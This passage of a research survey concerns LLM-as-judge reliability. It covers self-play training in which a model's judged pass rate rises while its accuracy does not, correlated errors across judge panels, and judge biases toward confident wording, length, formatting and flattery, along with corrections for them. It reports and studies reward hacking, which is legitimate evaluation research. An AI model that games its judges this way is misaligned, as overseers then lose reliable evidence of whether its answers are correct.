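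Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. The comparison between them is still fair because both methods judged the same pairs.

The results for four candidates were weaker. On 3,741 prompts, adding up each candidate's wins over the others raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of the prompts had all six possible comparisons. In a smaller test that ran all six, switching from separate scoring to pairwise judging lowered recovery from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40, while at least doubling the number of tokens used. GPT-5's 79.8% is far above its 21.0% on the main benchmark, which makes the two tests hard to compare. A developer who plans to choose among four candidates should therefore test the judge on four, because an improvement on pairs may not carry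 over.

### Long answers with one fault

Differences between candidates are harder to detect when the candidates are long. Research agents are language models that search for sources over many steps and write a report with citations. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took recorded runs of such agents and used a language model to plant one fault in a copy of each. Two annotators confirmed that the copy contained the fault and the original did not. A judge succeeded if it scored the original strictly higher than the copy.

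The best of 14 judges succeeded on 45.7% of the pairs with a reasoning fault, 54.5% of those with a tool-use fault, and 47.5% of those with a fault in the final report. These rates shouldn't be compared with a coin flip, because a tie counts as a failure. Qwen3-32B failed on every reasoning pair, which would happen if it gave both versions the same score, but not if it scored them at random. Many of the faults were small, such as two swapped citation numbers or "selenite" in place of "selenate". The benchmark measures how well judges detect single faults, whereas ordinary candidates usually differ in more than one way.

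Judges were more accurate when they scored single steps instead of whole runs. GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning faults, for example, rose from 37.1% for whole runs to 55.7% for single steps. Accuracy fell when the judge had to pick the original from a group that also held four to seven faulty versions, especially for whole runs, where it fell most. Some decline is unavoidable because the original has to outscore every faulty version instead of just one.

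### A rising pass rate with no gain in accuracy

The candidates in these audits came from generators that had not trained against the judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested one that had. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was both generator and judge in a self-play loop. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and graded them without seeing the correct answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained it to make accepted answers more likely relative to rejected answers to the same question. Zhou measured accuracy by comparing final answers with the correct ones on 1,319 separate test questions. Neither the judge nor the training had access to this check.

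During training, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. About 28% of the answers the judge accepted were correct before training. Afterwards about 21% were, close to the accuracy of all answers, so acceptance carried almost no information about correctness. In a control run, Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with a check of whether each answer matched the reference answer, and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by about three points. The gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, which shows that the judge's verdicts caused the gap to widen in the original run.

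The trained model's wrong answers were shorter on average than before training, so added length does not explain why the judge accepted them. They were neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

The gap between pass rate and accuracy follows from the acceptance rate used earlier, g·t + (1 − g)·f, where g is the share of correct candidates and t and f are the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong ones. Subtracting g gives

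gap = (1 − g)·f − g·(1 − t)

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. Since f is at most 1 and the second term can only reduce the gap, the gap cannot exceed 1 − g, the share of wrong answers. In one of Zhou's three runs, training raised f from 0.65 to 0.91 while t stayed near 0.96. With g at 0.20, the gap is 0.80 · 0.91 − 0.20 · 0.04, or about 0.72.

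This bound is an arithmetic identity that holds for any judge, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments provide evidence of how close the gap comes to the bound.

| Generator and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
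| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K variants, full reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low in the first two rows by turning off the model's reasoning and asking only for an answer and a short trace. A model that can reason freely about grade-school problems makes too few mistakes for the gap to become large. The low-accuracy rows are closer to what happens when a capable model works on problems it usually fails.

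Selection alone can also widen the gap. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and judge its own programs, then checked those judgments against hidden unit tests. The gap was 0.20 for a single program and 0.588 for best-of-16. Part of that increase is automatic, because a judge that accepts almost half of all programs will nearly always accept at least one of 16. The share of selected programs that passed the tests is more informative, and it rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

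In a related test on single programs, the judge accepted about 88% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. If every problem had the same mix of correct and wrong programs, those rates would have raised the share of correct selections from about 30% to 46%. The actual gain was much smaller, perhaps because the generator's programs for a given problem were usually all correct or all wrong, so the judge's choice rarely mattered. The judge may also be better at telling easy problems from hard ones than at comparing programs for the same problem, as GPT-5 was with Landesberg's prompts.

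### Why adding judges helped little

If judges made independent mistakes, a panel would reject many of the wrong answers that a single judge accepts. Zhou tested a panel on the answers from the GSM8K loop, counting an answer as accepted only if Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B all accepted it. The table gives the share of wrong answers accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
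|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three, if errors were independent | 24% | 47% |
| All three, measured | 44% | 55% |

After training, the panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. Shared mistakes explain only part of this, since even three independent judges with these error rates would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers. The training had also made each judge worse individually, including the two that were not used in it.

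Zhou explains this with a simple model. Suppose every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. A wrong answer that looks plausible enough will then pass all of them, and it will also pass any voting rule under which more votes to accept always make acceptance more likely. Training against one judge makes wrong answers look more plausible, so the other judges become more likely to accept them too. When Zhou trained the generator on the panel's joint verdict instead, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, a larger judge outside the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

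Larger models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If each pair of judges' errors has correlation ρ, the average error of n judges has 1 + (n − 1)·ρ times the variance it would have if they were independent. The panel therefore contains as much information as

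n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent judges. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

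The three frontier models in the second row were 91% to 93% accurate on pairs from RewardBench, a test set for judges, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Models from different companies shared errors about as often as models from the same company. Adding weaker open models to frontier ones raised the panel's equivalent size to 3.8 because the added judges were more independent. But they were also less accurate, so the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models.

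Kohli's panel of nine judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human labels as the reference. The panel was right 72.0% of the time on one dataset, where its best member scored 71.8%, and 77.7% on another, where its best member scored 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed on the first dataset, they were still wrong 9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. On RewardBench, the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges.

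Another option is to limit what a judge can overrule. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, let a 7-billion-parameter judge choose freely among candidate answers to 500 GSM8K questions. It was right on 56.8%, compared with 55.8% for a majority vote of the candidates. On 30 questions from another dataset, it got three fewer right than the vote, a gap of ten percentage points. A restricted rule, which for arithmetic required the judge to derive its own answer and check it, reached 58.2% on GSM8K, though its lead over the free judge could be due to chance.

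### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that a similar requirement removed most of the false positives from a Qwen3-4B judge. When told to solve each problem itself and reject when uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained generator's wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, and counted an acceptance only if the two matched. The false positive rate on the same 128 questions fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate throughout.

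A judge that solves a problem independently can accept a wrong candidate only if it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. The judge told to recompute had a false positive rate of 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so it cannot have been solving the problems independently and comparing answers. Zhou concludes that the visible candidate anchored its verdict.

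Anchoring may not explain the whole difference. The standard grading prompt required the output to start with the score and limited it to 256 tokens, which left the judge little room to work out a solution first. The acceptance rule also changed, from using the judge's score to checking whether two answers matched.

The practical gain is still large. When a fifth of the candidates are correct, a judge that accepts 97% of correct answers and 1.2% of wrong ones has a precision of about 95%, compared with 21% for the judge after self-play. Zhou also trained the generator using rewards from a version of the judge that solves the problem without seeing the candidate. This version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The change prevented the inflation but did not improve the generator's accuracy.

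This method checks whether each sample's answer matches the judge's own, instead of having the judge assess it without a reference. It therefore needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can match exactly. In Zhou's main test, the judge solved 93% of the problems and the restricted generator about 20%, so a user would have been better off with the judge's own answer. On the coding problems, the judge had to compare solutions instead of matching a number. Writing its own solution first reduced the best-of-16 gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

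The training results come from models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly on grade-school mathematics with reasoning suppressed. When Zhou repeated the loop five times with Gemma-3-12B as generator and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two. Llama-3.1-8B, a stricter judge of its own answers, showed a weaker effect. Self-play against a reference-free judge can produce a large gap, but the experiments don't show how often it would do so with the models that developers now train.

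### Explanations and the bar for acceptance

A plausible explanation can lead a judge to accept a wrong answer, even without any training against that judge. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 judges an image, a question and a candidate answer, and varied only the accompanying explanation. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. A plain justification lowered that by 12.7 percentage points and a step-by-step rationale by 13.8. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as the plain justification.

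With a plain justification, the judges also rejected fewer correct answers, by 10.7 points. Cai and colleagues distinguished how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones and how readily it accepts answers in general. On average, explanations made judges more ready to accept answers but had no clear effect on how well they told right from wrong. If half the candidates are correct, the average rates imply that a plain justification raises the pass rate from 67% to 79%, while precision falls only from 57% to 55%. A developer who used the pass rate to estimate accuracy would wrongly conclude that accuracy had improved.

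The effect of a more lenient judge depends on the selection rule. If the rule keeps every candidate that scores above a threshold, a more lenient judge lets in more correct and more wrong answers. If it keeps only the top-scoring candidate, leniency makes no difference when it raises every score equally, but a wrong answer with an explanation could beat a correct one without. Instructions can also change how lenient the judge is. On Zhou's coding problems, changing the wording from strict to lenient moved Llama-3.1-8B's best-of-16 gap from −0.11 to +0.72 on the same programs.

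Asking the multimodal judges to answer the question first increased their rejection of wrong answers by 13%, far less than in Zhou's test, and the effect varied between judges. One likely reason is that these judges answered only about half of the questions correctly themselves. They could also accept a candidate that contradicted their own answer, whereas Zhou's rule rejected any candidate that did not match. Even on a set of easier questions, which the judges answered with 93% accuracy, persuasive explanations lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

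## Paired-answer tests of confident wording and other style

Adding an explanation to an answer changes its length, tone and content together, so it is hard to tell which change affected the judge's verdict. In a paired-answer test, a researcher isolates the effect of wording by rewording an answer without changing its content and checking whether the verdict changes. "It's Nouakchott" and "I think it's Nouakchott" name the same city as the capital of Mauritania, so a judge of correctness should treat them alike. The first version is plain, the second is hedged (it expresses doubt), and a third, "I'm certain it's Nouakchott", is emphatic.

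The judge can see the versions one at a time or side by side. Separate verdicts are enough for keeping every answer that passes a threshold, but keeping only the top-scoring answer requires a ranking.

### Separate verdicts and direct comparisons

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested the same judge both ways. They took 320 short factual questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and wrote every answer in two styles: assertive, which stated the answer directly, and hedged, which began with words such as "I think" or "probably". Versions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English) brought the total to 5,120 answers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was given the correct answer throughout.

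When the judge graded one answer at a time, it accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. In the paired comparisons, it had to choose the more correct answer or declare a tie.

| Pair | Assertive chosen | Hedged chosen | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

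The judge almost never chose an assertive wrong answer over a correct one. But when both answers were correct, it almost always chose the assertive one, even though it could have declared a tie. Datta and Baitalik suggest that this is because a short, direct statement looks more like the reference answer. When both answers were wrong, the judge declared a tie 89% of the time, which fits that explanation because neither answer matches the reference.

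With this judge, a threshold rule would keep hedged and assertive correct answers at equal rates, so hedging would be as common in the training data as in the generator's output. A top-score rule based on comparisons would return a hedged answer only if the batch contained no correct assertive one. Suppose a generator is always right and hedges 90% of the time. The probability that all 16 candidates in a batch are hedged is 0.9¹⁶, so 19% of best-of-16 answers are hedged. If fine-tuning reproduces that share, almost none of the answers selected in the second round are hedged. Accuracy stays the same throughout, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would see no change.

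In an earlier pilot of 80 answers built from five questions, the judge accepted 19 of the 20 correct assertive answers but only 12 of the 20 correct hedged ones. When Datta and Baitalik read the errors, they found that some of the hedged templates, especially the Hindi ones, were unnatural or ambiguous enough for the judge to misread. They rewrote the templates and added automatic checks, and the gap disappeared in the full test. Most of the ten remaining errors were also faults in the test. Seven came from a question where the judge accepted "Luna" for the Moon, which the answer key listed as wrong.

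The preference in direct comparisons appeared in the pilot and remained after the repair. However, it comes from one inexpensive model judging single-sentence answers with one prompt.

### Earlier tests that found a penalty for hedging

Studies from 2024 had found that judges marked down hedged answers even when they saw each answer on its own. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER, for which GPT-4o added hedges or emphatic phrases to existing answers and people checked the results. As in the later study, the judges had a reference answer. The table shows how two of the five judges treated 1,000 answers GPT-4 wrote to trivia questions, 844 of them correct.

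| Judge | Wording | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Plain | 95.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Emphatic | 90.1% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Hedged | 47.8% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | Plain | 94.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | Emphatic | 94.4% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | Hedged | 91.8% | 23.8% |

Hedging made the smaller judge much stricter with both correct and wrong answers. Hedging all 1,000 answers instead of stating them plainly would cut the number it accepts by more than half and raise precision slightly, from 91% to 95%. In a batch of hedged and plain answers, a threshold rule would keep correct hedged answers about half as often as correct plain ones. Hedging had only a small effect on the larger judge.

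Two differences could explain why Datta and Baitalik found no such penalty. The judge that reacted most strongly in EMBER was a small model. Some of the hedges were also stronger than "I think". One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could take for a refusal. Running both judges on both sets of answers would show which difference matters more.

Lee and colleagues also tested pairs in which one answer was correct. Judges generally preferred plain wording to emphatic wording, and emphatic wording to hedged wording. Adding hedges to a stronger model's answers switched more than 30% of the judges' preferences to the weaker model. The hedges did not sway human judges, who chose based on correctness.

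An open-source reward model ranked the styles in the same order. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave it questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the formula for reward models, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged openings means that a labeler would prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time.

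The human comparisons used to train that reward model showed a much weaker preference against hedged wording, which appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. The reward model may have magnified this small preference. But an opening with no answer is unlike anything in its training data, so the gap could be smaller for complete answers.

These rankings imply that selection favors answers that express no doubt, rather than answers that insist on their certainty. Readers may respond to both in much the same way. In an experiment by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, people chose to rely on an AI system's answer nearly 90% of the time when it opened emphatically and about as often when it opened plainly. When it opened with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

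In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how stated confidence scores affect reward models. They compared two copies of the same answer, one with an added line giving its confidence as 7 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the other with a line giving it as 0 to 3. The reward models they tested consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence copy, even when the original dataset marked the answer as the worse of two.

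Scoring answers separately also protects less against a bias toward confident wording when there is no correct answer to check against. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models graded job interview answers. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, and every model scored the hedged answers lower. A cut-off of 3 for keeping samples would fall between those averages.

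The procedure a judge follows to compare answers also affects how much assertive wording sways its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and measured how far verdicts moved toward it. The shift was 4 to 11 percentage points under a baseline procedure, at most 2 points under the most resistant of three procedures, and 8 to 14 points under the least resistant.

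### Giving the worse answer the better style

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that tests whether style leads a judge to prefer the worse answer. It starts from pairs of answers for which people had recorded a preference. For the assertiveness test, a language model rewrote the worse answer to sound confident and removed confident phrasing from the better one. A stronger model then discarded pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better, leaving 351. The benchmark measures the percentage of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting. The table gives this percentage for seven of the 18 judges, along with results from similar tests of other features.

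| Judge | Assertiveness | Length | Attractive formatting | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 8.1 |
| o4-mini | 10.3 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 9.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 39.7 |
| Prometheus-7B (trained to grade) | 68.4 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 45.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 6.3 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 13.7 |
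| GRM-Llama3-8B (reward model) | 28.1 | 21.4 | 50.2 | 16.6 |

Assertiveness was a smaller problem for the stronger judges than length or formatting. Small models trained specifically to grade did worse than general-purpose ones. A judge's accuracy on the original pairs poorly predicted how often its verdicts changed. Two reward models both got about 83% of those pairs right, but one changed its verdicts twice as often overall as the other.

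The percentages overstate the effect of style because any rewriting changes some verdicts by chance. Across all twelve of the benchmark's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. Prometheus-7B's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 46.1%, too large a drop to be due to chance.

These pairs are harder to judge than Datta and Baitalik's in one respect, because the judge has no reference answer and the two answers may differ only slightly in quality. The benchmark's results are consistent with the earlier quality-plus-style example, in which style decides more of the selections as candidates become closer in quality.

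### Length, lists, jargon and flattery

Whether a preference for style is a bias depends partly on what readers want. A numbered list, for example, can be easier to use than a paragraph with the same content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore collected human preferences alongside those of four reward models and three general-purpose judges. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature, then rewrite them again to remove it, so both versions contained traces of the rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

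The judges chose the longer version in 60.1% of the pairs and the version with a list in 89.5%. People also liked lists, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs that tested jargon and vagueness. The general-purpose judges preferred the answer that praised the user's opinion about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Across all the features, the judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

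Part of this comes from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons behind the four reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn these preferences as shortcuts and then apply them where people would not. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

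*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a wider gap on formatting. On 30 pairs with the same content in Markdown (headings, lists and bold text) and in plain prose, two annotators preferred the Markdown 57% of the time, while four of five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough because it comes from so few annotators. The two studies also used different texts and raters, so people's preference for structure may vary with the kind of answer.

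In the full test, Soumik scored each judge from −1 to 1, taking the share of pairs in which it chose the version with the feature minus the share in which it chose the version without it. For length, each pair had an answer and a padded version of it that added no new facts.

| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
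| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward concise answers, but by a margin of only six pairs out of 50 (−0.12). All five judges chose a complete answer over a cut-off copy 88% to 100% of the time, so they usually preferred extra length when it was useful. Subtracting points for length would help with Llama 3.3 but could make Claude's judgments worse.

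Stronger judges are less swayed by padding. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same innocuous text to answers and measured judges' bias toward the padded ones. The bias measure fell from 0.547 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model to about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. This was an association among eight judges on one dataset, and the strongest judges still had some bias.

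### Corrections and what they cost

The simplest corrections change how a developer prompts the judge. Soumik's most effective correction was to ask for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, run each comparison twice with the answers in opposite orders, and record a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences on 400 comparisons from 58.0% to 69.5%, but doubled the number of calls. The judge's preference for Markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, so the improvement did not come from ignoring format. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning lowered that preference to 0.49 without a second call.

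Judging each pair in both orders can also lower accuracy. When Soumik tried it on pairs in which the worse answer was designed to look attractive, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0%, because a correct verdict in one order counted as a tie whenever the judge was wrong in the other.

Developers can also retrain the judge on examples where the unwanted feature appears in the worse answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the reward models they had tested. Their rate of disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not preferred lists or flattery more than people did, so the training made them score both too low. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

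JudgeBiasBench used a similar approach with more features. For a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of correct verdicts that became wrong fell from 31.2% to 9.3%. Accuracy also fell, from 79.8% to 77.2% on the original pairs and from 60.6% to 56.6% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons.

That reward model was also more accurate on the altered pairs (83.7%) than on the originals, which may be a sign of overcorrection. In most of the training examples and test pairs, the worse answer had the suspect feature, so a judge could score well by penalizing confident wording or attractive formatting. Testing the model on pairs in which the better answer had the feature would show whether it had learned to ignore style or to penalize it.

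Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, avoid retraining by editing only the reward model's last layer. That layer computes a score r = w·h + b, where h is a list of numbers representing the answer and w holds the weight of each. The method estimates a direction C along which h changes with a feature such as length or confidence, and replaces the weights with

w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

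At λ = 1, moving h along C no longer changes the score. This also removes any information about quality that lies along C, so the method chooses λ for each feature to keep the loss of accuracy on separate data within a set limit. For a new dataset, it uses the answers and their scores to pick which features to correct, and needs no labels showing which answers are better.

The average accuracy of five reward models on JudgeBiasBench rose from 67.0% to 73.9%. On pairs where human preference ran against style, it rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is only about chance. The researchers also used one edited model for best-of-N with N up to 256. The selected answers were less wordy, and another language model rated their quality about the same.

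All these methods try to make the judge indifferent to style or wary of it. Leng and colleagues instead taught a reward model to prefer confidence when it was deserved. They fine-tuned it on copies of good and bad answers with high and low confidence scores, minimizing

loss = −log σ(r(good, high) − r(good, low)) − log σ(r(bad, low) − r(bad, high))

The first term is small when a good answer scores better with high stated confidence, and the second is small when a bad answer scores better with low stated confidence. Afterwards the reward model gave higher scores to low confidence on answers marked as worse, and its ability to rank ordinary answers did not change significantly. This correction needs labels for which answers are good, and it passes on any errors in them.

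### When confident wording is evidence

If a generator is calibrated in its wording, meaning it tends to sound sure when it is right and unsure when it is wrong, a judge that cannot solve the problem loses information by ignoring that wording. By Bayes' rule, confident wording should multiply the odds that an answer is correct by a/b, where a is the share of correct answers that sound confident and b is the share of wrong answers that do.

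Early chatbots had some of this calibration. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues prompted nine models from 2023 to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions. The emphatic answers were correct 53% of the time, and the hedged ones 32%. A judge given one answer of each kind, independent of each other, and told only that exactly one was right would be correct about 71% of the time by choosing the emphatic answer.

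However, those percentages pool many questions. Like the overall correlations in Landesberg's audit, they may mostly reflect differences between easy and hard questions, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same question.

How well confident wording predicts correctness also depends on the generator. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested three models in five languages. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it expressed strong certainty, but 15% of those answers were still wrong. Two Llama 3.1 models were no more accurate when they expressed strong certainty, and 39% and 49% of those answers were wrong. For these two models a/b is close to 1, so favoring confident wording would not help a judge select correct answers.

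The calibration argument cannot explain Datta and Baitalik's result for pairs of correct answers, because the judge already had the reference and did not need the wording as a clue. A judge could reasonably prefer a direct statement of something known to be true, but if it were rewarding well-placed confidence, it would also prefer the hedged version of a wrong answer. When both answers were wrong and GPT-4o-mini did choose, it picked the assertive one 116 times and the hedged one 30 times. The reward models in Leng and colleagues' test also preferred high confidence on both good and bad answers.

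Paired-answer tests cannot show whether a judge without a reference answer is wrong to rely on confident wording. The researcher chooses which answer sounds confident, which breaks any link between wording and accuracy in the generator's own output. A judge that used a real link sensibly would therefore also fail JudgeBiasBench's assertiveness test. The test measures how much a judge relies on confident wording, and whether that degree of reliance is justified depends on the generator.

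To test whether a judge's preference for confident wording helps it choose correct answers, a developer would need to draw many answers to each prompt from the generator, mark them right or wrong, and compare the accuracy of confident and hedged answers to the same prompt. The judge could then select twice, once from the original answers and once from copies rewritten in the same neutral style. If its selections are more accurate with the original wording, the wording carried useful information. Otherwise, the preference for confidence is a bias. A result from one round of expert iteration might not hold in the next, because a generator trained on confident answers that the judge selected may stop hedging when it is wrong.

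## Training experiments and published training pipelines

A model fine-tuned on selected samples often scores higher than before, but the selection may account for little of the gain, because any training on text in the right format can help. Researchers can separate the two effects with a comparison arm, a second copy of the model trained the same way on samples chosen by another rule.

### The first loops

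For comparison, Zelikman and colleagues fine-tuned their model in STaR to give answers directly, without reasoning. This version scored 60.0% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, compared with 72.5% for the model trained on its own accepted reasoning. On GSM8K, the direct-answer version scored 5.8%, compared with 10.7% for the model trained on reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues ran a single round of rejection sampling on GSM8K (*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, 2023). They fine-tuned Llama models on human-written solutions, sampled many solutions from the resulting models, kept the correct ones whose calculations differed from one another, and added these to the training data. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 49.3% when the samples came from several models. Weaker models gained more than stronger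 ones.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) repeated the loop with Google's PaLM 2 models, using a method called ReST-EM. Accuracy on competition mathematics kept rising with further rounds. On a set of programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round. Test accuracy then fell while training accuracy kept rising, which suggests overfitting to a small set of problems.

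*BRiTE* (2025) treats these methods as forms of expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating something unobserved and refitting the model to that estimate. Here, the unobserved part is the reasoning that leads to a known answer. Sampling and filtering roughly estimate this reasoning, and fine-tuning refits the model to it.

### Accepted, rejected and random samples

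The most direct way to test a filter is to train on what it rejects. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) sampled five solutions from Qwen3-4B for each problem in a large programming set and ran them on newly generated tests. It kept the 4,989 problems with at least one passing and one failing solution, and built three training sets with one solution per problem: one that passed, one that failed, or one picked at random. The table gives results on 105 separate problems.

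| Training data | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Accepted solutions | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Rejected solutions | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Random solutions | 32.8% | 57.1% |

Training on any of the three sets made the model worse at solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1). Accepted solutions lowered pass@1 the least, and they raised the chance of success in ten attempts, which depends on the variety of the model's answers as well as their quality. The random set contained both correct and wrong solutions, so its pass@1 should fall between those of the other two sets. It fell below both, which suggests that differences of a point or two are within the noise of this test.

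A second experiment kept the problems and the training method fixed and changed only the verifier. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems, once with their own tests and once with those of an existing dataset, TACO. On programs from a 7-billion-parameter model, TACO's tests had an average precision of 61%, compared with 79% for the new tests. On the hardest problems, precision was 18% for TACO's tests and 56% for the new ones. Training with TACO's tests lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 37.0% and left pass@10 at 57.1%. Training with the new tests raised them to 39.4% and 64.8%. The new tests also accepted more of the correct programs, so the comparison does not separate the harm of accepting incorrect programs from that of rejecting correct ones.

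### Failed runs with the bad steps masked

A coding agent may take dozens of steps to fix a bug, and rejection sampling discards all of them if a single test fails at the end. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the useful steps. They took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs from a public dataset and had Claude Sonnet 4 label each step of the failed runs as good, unnecessary or harmful. They left the harmful steps in the text that the student model read but masked them, which means training did not raise their probability, so the student could learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

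The student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and the researchers tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Runs | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% |
| All runs | 10,000 | 28.5% |
| Successful runs only | 5,000 | 30.9% |
| Failed runs only | 5,000 | 28.5% |
| Failed runs only, harmful steps masked | 5,000 | 29.7% |
| All runs, harmful steps masked in failed runs | 10,000 | 32.2% |
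| All runs, harmful steps masked throughout | 10,000 | 29.4% |

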